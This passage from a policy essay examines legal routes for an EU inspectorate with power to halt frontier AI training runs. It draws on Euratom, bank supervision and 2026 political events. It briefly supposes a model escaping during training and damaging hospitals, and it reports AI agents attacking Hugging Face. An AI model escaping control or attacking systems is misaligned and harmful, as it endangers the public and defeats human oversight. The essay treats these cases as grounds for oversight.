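| Ordinary legislation (Article 114 TFEU) | A majority in the European Parliament and 15 of 27 governments representing 65% of the population | Bank resolution regulation: 12 months from proposal | Registers, inspections, stop orders and probably administration, if linked to the market |
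| Gap-filling clause (Article 352 TFEU) | All 27 governments and the Parliament's consent | Merger regulation of 1989: 16 years from proposal | Similar powers where the link to the market is weaker |

Counting work on the proposed constitution that supplied much of its text, the Lisbon Treaty took almost eight years rather than 28 months. A convention began drafting that constitution in 2002, and French and Dutch voters rejected it in 2005. Irish voters rejected Lisbon in 2008 and approved it only in a second referendum. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and a campaign there over a power to take control of AI developers could be just as difficult. The EU also has a simplified amendment procedure, but governments may not use it to give the EU new powers.

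A separate AI community would face the same problem. In 1957 the six governments were creating most of their institutions from scratch, but the EU treaties now limit each institution to the powers they give it. A community that used the Commission and the Court of Justice would need an amendment to those treaties as well as its own treaty. Governments could ratify both together, but one refusal would still block the plan. However, a separate treaty would confine unusually strong powers to one subject, which might reassure governments that the Commission could not use them elsewhere.

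### What willing states could do without the others

The European Stability Mechanism is a rescue fund that euro countries set up in 2012. Its treaty took effect once states providing 90% of the capital had ratified it, so a small country could not delay the rest. An AI treaty could similarly take effect once the countries with most of Europe's large computing sites had ratified it.

Thomas Pringle, an Irish member of parliament, challenged the rescue fund, but the Court of Justice upheld it in November 2012. The judges allowed the Commission and the European Central Bank (ECB) to carry out tasks for the fund, noting that these tasks gave them no power to make decisions of their own. An order to stop a training run is such a decision, so the willing states would probably need their own inspectorate to issue orders, while Commission staff prepared cases and checked compliance.

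The states would also need a court. Article 273 TFEU lets them take disputes under such a treaty to the Court of Justice, but it does not cover appeals by companies. They could set up a joint court, as states did for patents. The Unified Patent Court agreement was signed in February 2013 but entered into force only in June 2023, after complaints in Germany's constitutional court and Britain's withdrawal delayed it. Countries outside the EU could not easily join such a court. In 2011 the Court of Justice rejected an earlier patent plan that included them, partly because the proposed court would have applied EU law outside the EU's own court system.

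Partial membership has a practical weakness too. A developer could move its training to an EU country that had not signed and keep selling its models throughout the single market. The signatories could not simply shut those models out, because EU rules on free trade and the AI Act would still bind them.

### How far ordinary legislation could go

Article 114 allows the EU to pass laws that improve how its single market works. The EU has already used it to create very strong powers over companies, through the directive on temporary administrators for banks and the regulation on bank resolution.

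The Court has accepted direct orders to private parties on the same basis. Britain had challenged a law that let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The advocate general thought the law needed unanimous agreement under Article 352, but in 2014 the judges upheld it under Article 114 because different national bans could have disrupted the market.

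These precedents weaken the case for a new treaty. The EU could argue that separate national rules on data centres and dangerous training would fragment the market for computing services, and on that basis give the Commission or an agency the power to inspect, halt training runs and appoint administrators. This argument is untested for AI. In 2000 the Court annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because parts of it did too little for the single market, and it could annul a safety law with a weak economic justification for the same reason.

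An EU law would probably still leave out a company that trained a model in its own data centre purely for its own research, because such a company would have only a weak link to the market. It could also hardly require armed forces to report that they had lost control of a model, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

Article 352 could help with the first gap. It lets the EU act towards one of its existing objectives when the treaties provide no specific power, but it cannot extend the EU's responsibilities beyond those treaties. It also requires unanimity, which makes it slow. For example, the Commission proposed a merger regulation in 1973, and governments did not adopt it until December 1989. Germany's government would also need its parliament to pass a law before it could vote in favour.

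The sensible course is to start with Article 114. Inspection rights and stop orders could come into force while governments argued about the rest, and experience with them would show whether administration was needed. A treaty would then need to cover only military reporting, purely internal research and any power the Court had struck down.

### Why the Euratom Treaty cannot simply be stretched

Extending the Euratom treaty to AI would be no easier than writing a new treaty, because all 27 states would have to ratify an amendment to the Community's objectives. Euratom's inspection powers apply to ores, source materials and special fissile materials. The Council can add to the last category by qualified majority, but only other fissile materials, which cannot include chips. Article 203 lets governments fill gaps in the treaty unanimously, but only to achieve the Community's existing objectives,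 which are all nuclear.

It would also carry over Euratom's defects, above all the European Parliament's weak role. On most Euratom laws, the Council must ask the Parliament for an opinion but may ignore it. The Parliament need not even be consulted on the safeguards regulation, which the Commission writes and the Council approves. In 2013 the Council used the Euratom Treaty to set limits for radioactive substances in drinking water. The Parliament sued, arguing that the limits belonged under environmental law, which would have given it an equal say, but it lost the case in 2015.

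An AI treaty should give the Parliament an equal vote on the rules on who faces inspection and on what grounds the Commission can stop a run. The Parliament does not need to take part in emergency decisions, which have to be made within hours. It could instead approve the head of the inspectorate and question that person in private about individual cases, as it already does with the chair of the ECB's supervisory board.

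### Existing proposals and their means of enforcement

The draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It has the harshest enforcement terms. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. A new agency would answer to a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. No member would have a veto. A majority could order a challenge inspection, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours. That country could reject individual inspectors. It would face no more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council raised the limit.

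After a violation, the council could require closer monitoring, demand the surrender of chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, member states could sabotage a project by cyberattack or destroy its hardware by force, even in a country that had never joined. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable.

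Despite these threats, the proposed agency would have less authority over companies than Euratom has. It could pause a declared run that looked dangerous, but most of the draft's duties fall on governments, which would have to control developers through national law. Companies would also have no court to appeal to. EU members have courts and police to enforce orders, so a European treaty would not need the draft's military provisions, but it should borrow the protection for whistleblowers, which forbids retaliation and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them.

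Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* suggests a body, initially led by the EU, that would avoid both state coercion and treaty ratification. Its mandate would cover only catastrophic risks, so that countries with different views on privacy or free speech could join. It would license the programming interfaces through which customers use powerful models. A developer or user that broke the rules could lose its licence or access keys, or appear on a public blacklist.

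This could work quickly against a commercial service, and an emergency team could meet within hours. Bayer acknowledges that developers could bypass the system with unregistered interfaces or closed systems. Closed systems are the more serious weakness for a Euratom-style treaty, because a model in training has no customers to cut off. It is also unclear why a developer would accept the licensing system if no government required it.

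Plans for a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, have a different purpose. *Building CERN for AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a research institution to develop trustworthy AI at a cost of €30–35 billion over three years. EU countries could set it up as a joint undertaking, a kind of public partnership that needs no new treaty, and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join. The plan includes strict oversight of the institution's own work but gives it no power over other developers.

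Hoos and Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, complain that the Commission has applied the CERN label to its gigafactories and research grants without copying what made CERN successful. Twelve states founded CERN by treaty in 1954, which gave it independence and stable funding. Hoos and Irgens are writing about research, but an AI laboratory modelled on CERN could also help an inspectorate by training engineers who understand frontier models and do not depend on a developer for their careers.

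Governments have already negotiated one binding AI treaty, the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its terms show how little governments were willing to accept. According to GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a policy brief from December 2025, each state may decide whether and how to apply the convention's obligations to private companies. National security is exempt, and negotiators postponed deciding how to check compliance. Fifteen months after opening for signature, the convention still lacked the only five ratifications it needed to enter into force. The United States signed it under President Biden, but GPPi considers ratification under President Trump highly unlikely.

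### What governments and developers wanted in late 2026

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed a slowdown in her annual speech on 16 September. She warned about hacking and self-improving models. Referring to the developers' calls for restraint, she said, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) also reports her plan to work with Canada and Britain on evaluating models, verification and early warning.

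None of this was a request for new powers. According to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026), von der Leyen offered to invite the leading developers to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still had no credible plan for a system that might escape meaningful human control.

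National leaders cared more about competitiveness. At their first summit on AI, in Dublin on 13 November, the EU's 27 leaders called mainly for more investment and closer cooperation, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron wanted European AI companies to find computing power, capital and customers within Europe. But António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed the importance of supervision and said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027.

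Britain, though outside the EU, has used stronger language. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). He wants a G20 agreement in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A principle that 20 very different governments could accept is unlikely to include inspectors with the power to override them.

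American officials have argued that slowing down could help China overtake the United States. At a summit in September, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replied that American courts and state laws were producing protections similar to Europe's anyway. The US government argued the opposite at the same summit (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

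China's government has shown more interest in new international bodies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. But the proposal was for cooperation between governments and did not offer foreign inspectors any authority over Chinese companies.

The developers disagree among themselves. On 12 September, Anthropic's Amodei called for competing companies to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside them. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed a few days later, arguing that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely (Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*).

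### The conditions of 1957, one by one

In 1956 the United States offered the six governments nuclear fuel, but it would deal with them as a group only if they created a common authority with real powers. Nobody puts similar pressure on Europe today. The American government sells Europe its chips without asking for a European inspectorate, and its warnings about China discourage creating one. This could change if Congress passed one of the bills that would let the federal government shut down dangerous systems. American officials would then have a reason to want a European authority with the same power, because a developer could otherwise move a halted training run to Europe.

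The developers might partly replace the missing supplier, because they want something that governments can give. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei asked for an exemption from American antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate a slowdown. European competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, so the EU could offer legal protection for such an agreement on condition that the participants accepted inspections. That would be a smaller bargain than exchanging fuel for controls, and it would not attract a company like Meta that does not want to slow down.

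No EU member's work on AI causes the alarm among its neighbours that West Germany's nuclear plans caused in the 1950s. Europeans worry more about depending on the United States and falling behind China, and inspecting one another's data centres would solve neither problem. Inspections could seem to make both worse if developers responded by building elsewhere.

Europe's AI industry is young, as its nuclear industry was in 1957. It has few frontier developers, and most of the planned gigafactories do not yet exist, so an inspection rule would disrupt few existing operations. But the companies with the most to lose are among the richest in the world, and they already lobby in Brussels. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, accuses the Commission of joining with the industry to weaken digital rules. European developers also have access to EU leaders. Arthur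 Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, was one of two outside speakers invited to brief them in Dublin. The other was Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who warns about AI's dangers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*).

Europe now lacks computing power as it once lacked energy, but governments do not agree on the remedy. An EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). Two months earlier, the EU's industrial AI envoy had advised commissioners to focus on using AI productively instead of chasing American and Chinese models (Stanciuc, *EU's AI envoy tells commissioners to focus on using AI*, 2026).

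Von der Leyen expects the gigafactories to attract about €30 billion. A dispute between governments over how much of the EU's 2028–34 budget to spend on competitiveness has held up the plan. This dispute provides the closest equivalent to the American fuel offer, because governments that pay for a gigafactory in another country could insist on common inspections in return, and the host would have a strong reason to agree. But the shortage of public money also makes governments reluctant to impose rules that might discourage private investors.

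Experience with common institutions has improved more than any other condition. When the Euratom treaty was signed in 1957, the High Authority for coal and steel had been operating for less than five years. EU governments have since accepted decades of competition inspections and let the ECB remove bank managers. They would know what they were agreeing to, though familiarity can also make them cautious. Many now resent some of the Commission's decisions, and the AI Office has yet to show that it can use the powers it already has.

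The last condition is an exemption for military programmes, which would be easy to offer but would limit the treaty's reach. France would not have signed the Euratom Treaty without one. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both exclude national security, so governments will expect a similar exemption here. Offering it would remove a likely reason for them to refuse. However, France was the only founder preparing to build a bomb in 1957, whereas all 27 members could use an exemption for AI.

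The political conditions favour European legislation more than a treaty. Governments are used to common regulators and have few domestic sites to protect, which makes either route easier, but they lack a reason to accept the slower and riskier process of ratifying a treaty.

### Could a shock make agreement possible?

A serious incident could supply that reason. The Suez crisis helped French and German leaders settle in a day most of what had divided them for months. More recently, the euro crisis led national governments to give up their long-held insistence on supervising their own banks. The leaders of the euro countries agreed to a common supervisor in June 2012, and it started work 28 months later with powers that would have seemed unrealistic before the crisis.

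An AI disaster could have a similar effect because it would show the limits of national action. Suppose a model escaped during training in one European country and damaged hospitals in five others. The governments of those five could not inspect the developer or stop its next training run, and their voters would want to know why. The developer's own government might also prefer a common authority to being solely responsible for the next failure. CFG's *AI Preparedness* includes a scenario in which an incident, or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, leads governments to negotiate verification and possibly a pause. Europe's experience of regulation would be useful in such negotiations.

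The events of 2026 show that governments can go through repeated AI incidents without giving up any authority. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Burnham said in November that there was evidence of AI assistance in a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry. The Dublin summit came after a year of incidents with AI agents, yet Stanciuc describes its agenda as "competitiveness first". These incidents killed nobody, so a worse one might change more minds.

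The Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive fallout across Europe but led to very little common control of nuclear safety. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and within five months governments agreed on a convention that obliges states to report nuclear accidents. A convention on the safety of nuclear plants took until 1994, and it relies on states reviewing one another's reports, with no inspectors who can close a reactor. Euratom had no general directive on the safety of nuclear installations until 2009, and even that directive left national regulators in charge.

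Governments under pressure may also put their own countries first. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, France and Germany restricted exports of protective equipment to other EU countries. After an AI disaster, a government might take control of its leading developer and keep the models for itself. CFG recognises that cooperation could break down into an unstable pause, with development continuing in secret. If the shock were a model that nobody could shut down, even the eight months the rescue fund needed would be far too long.

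A shock would probably bring faster reporting duties and perhaps a power to stop training, which a qualified majority could adopt under Article 114. Governments would be less likely to let outsiders run a developer unless they got something in return. Even during the euro crisis, leaders tied common supervision of banks to the prospect that the rescue fund could support them directly. Access to shared computing capacity could be the equivalent incentive for AI.

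A shock also helps most when a text is ready. By the time of Suez, Spaak's committee had published its report and the six governments had been negotiating for months. Nobody has yet drafted the equivalent for AI in Europe. If the Commission wanted one, an obvious time to ask for a mandate would be when the leaders return to the subject in February 2027.
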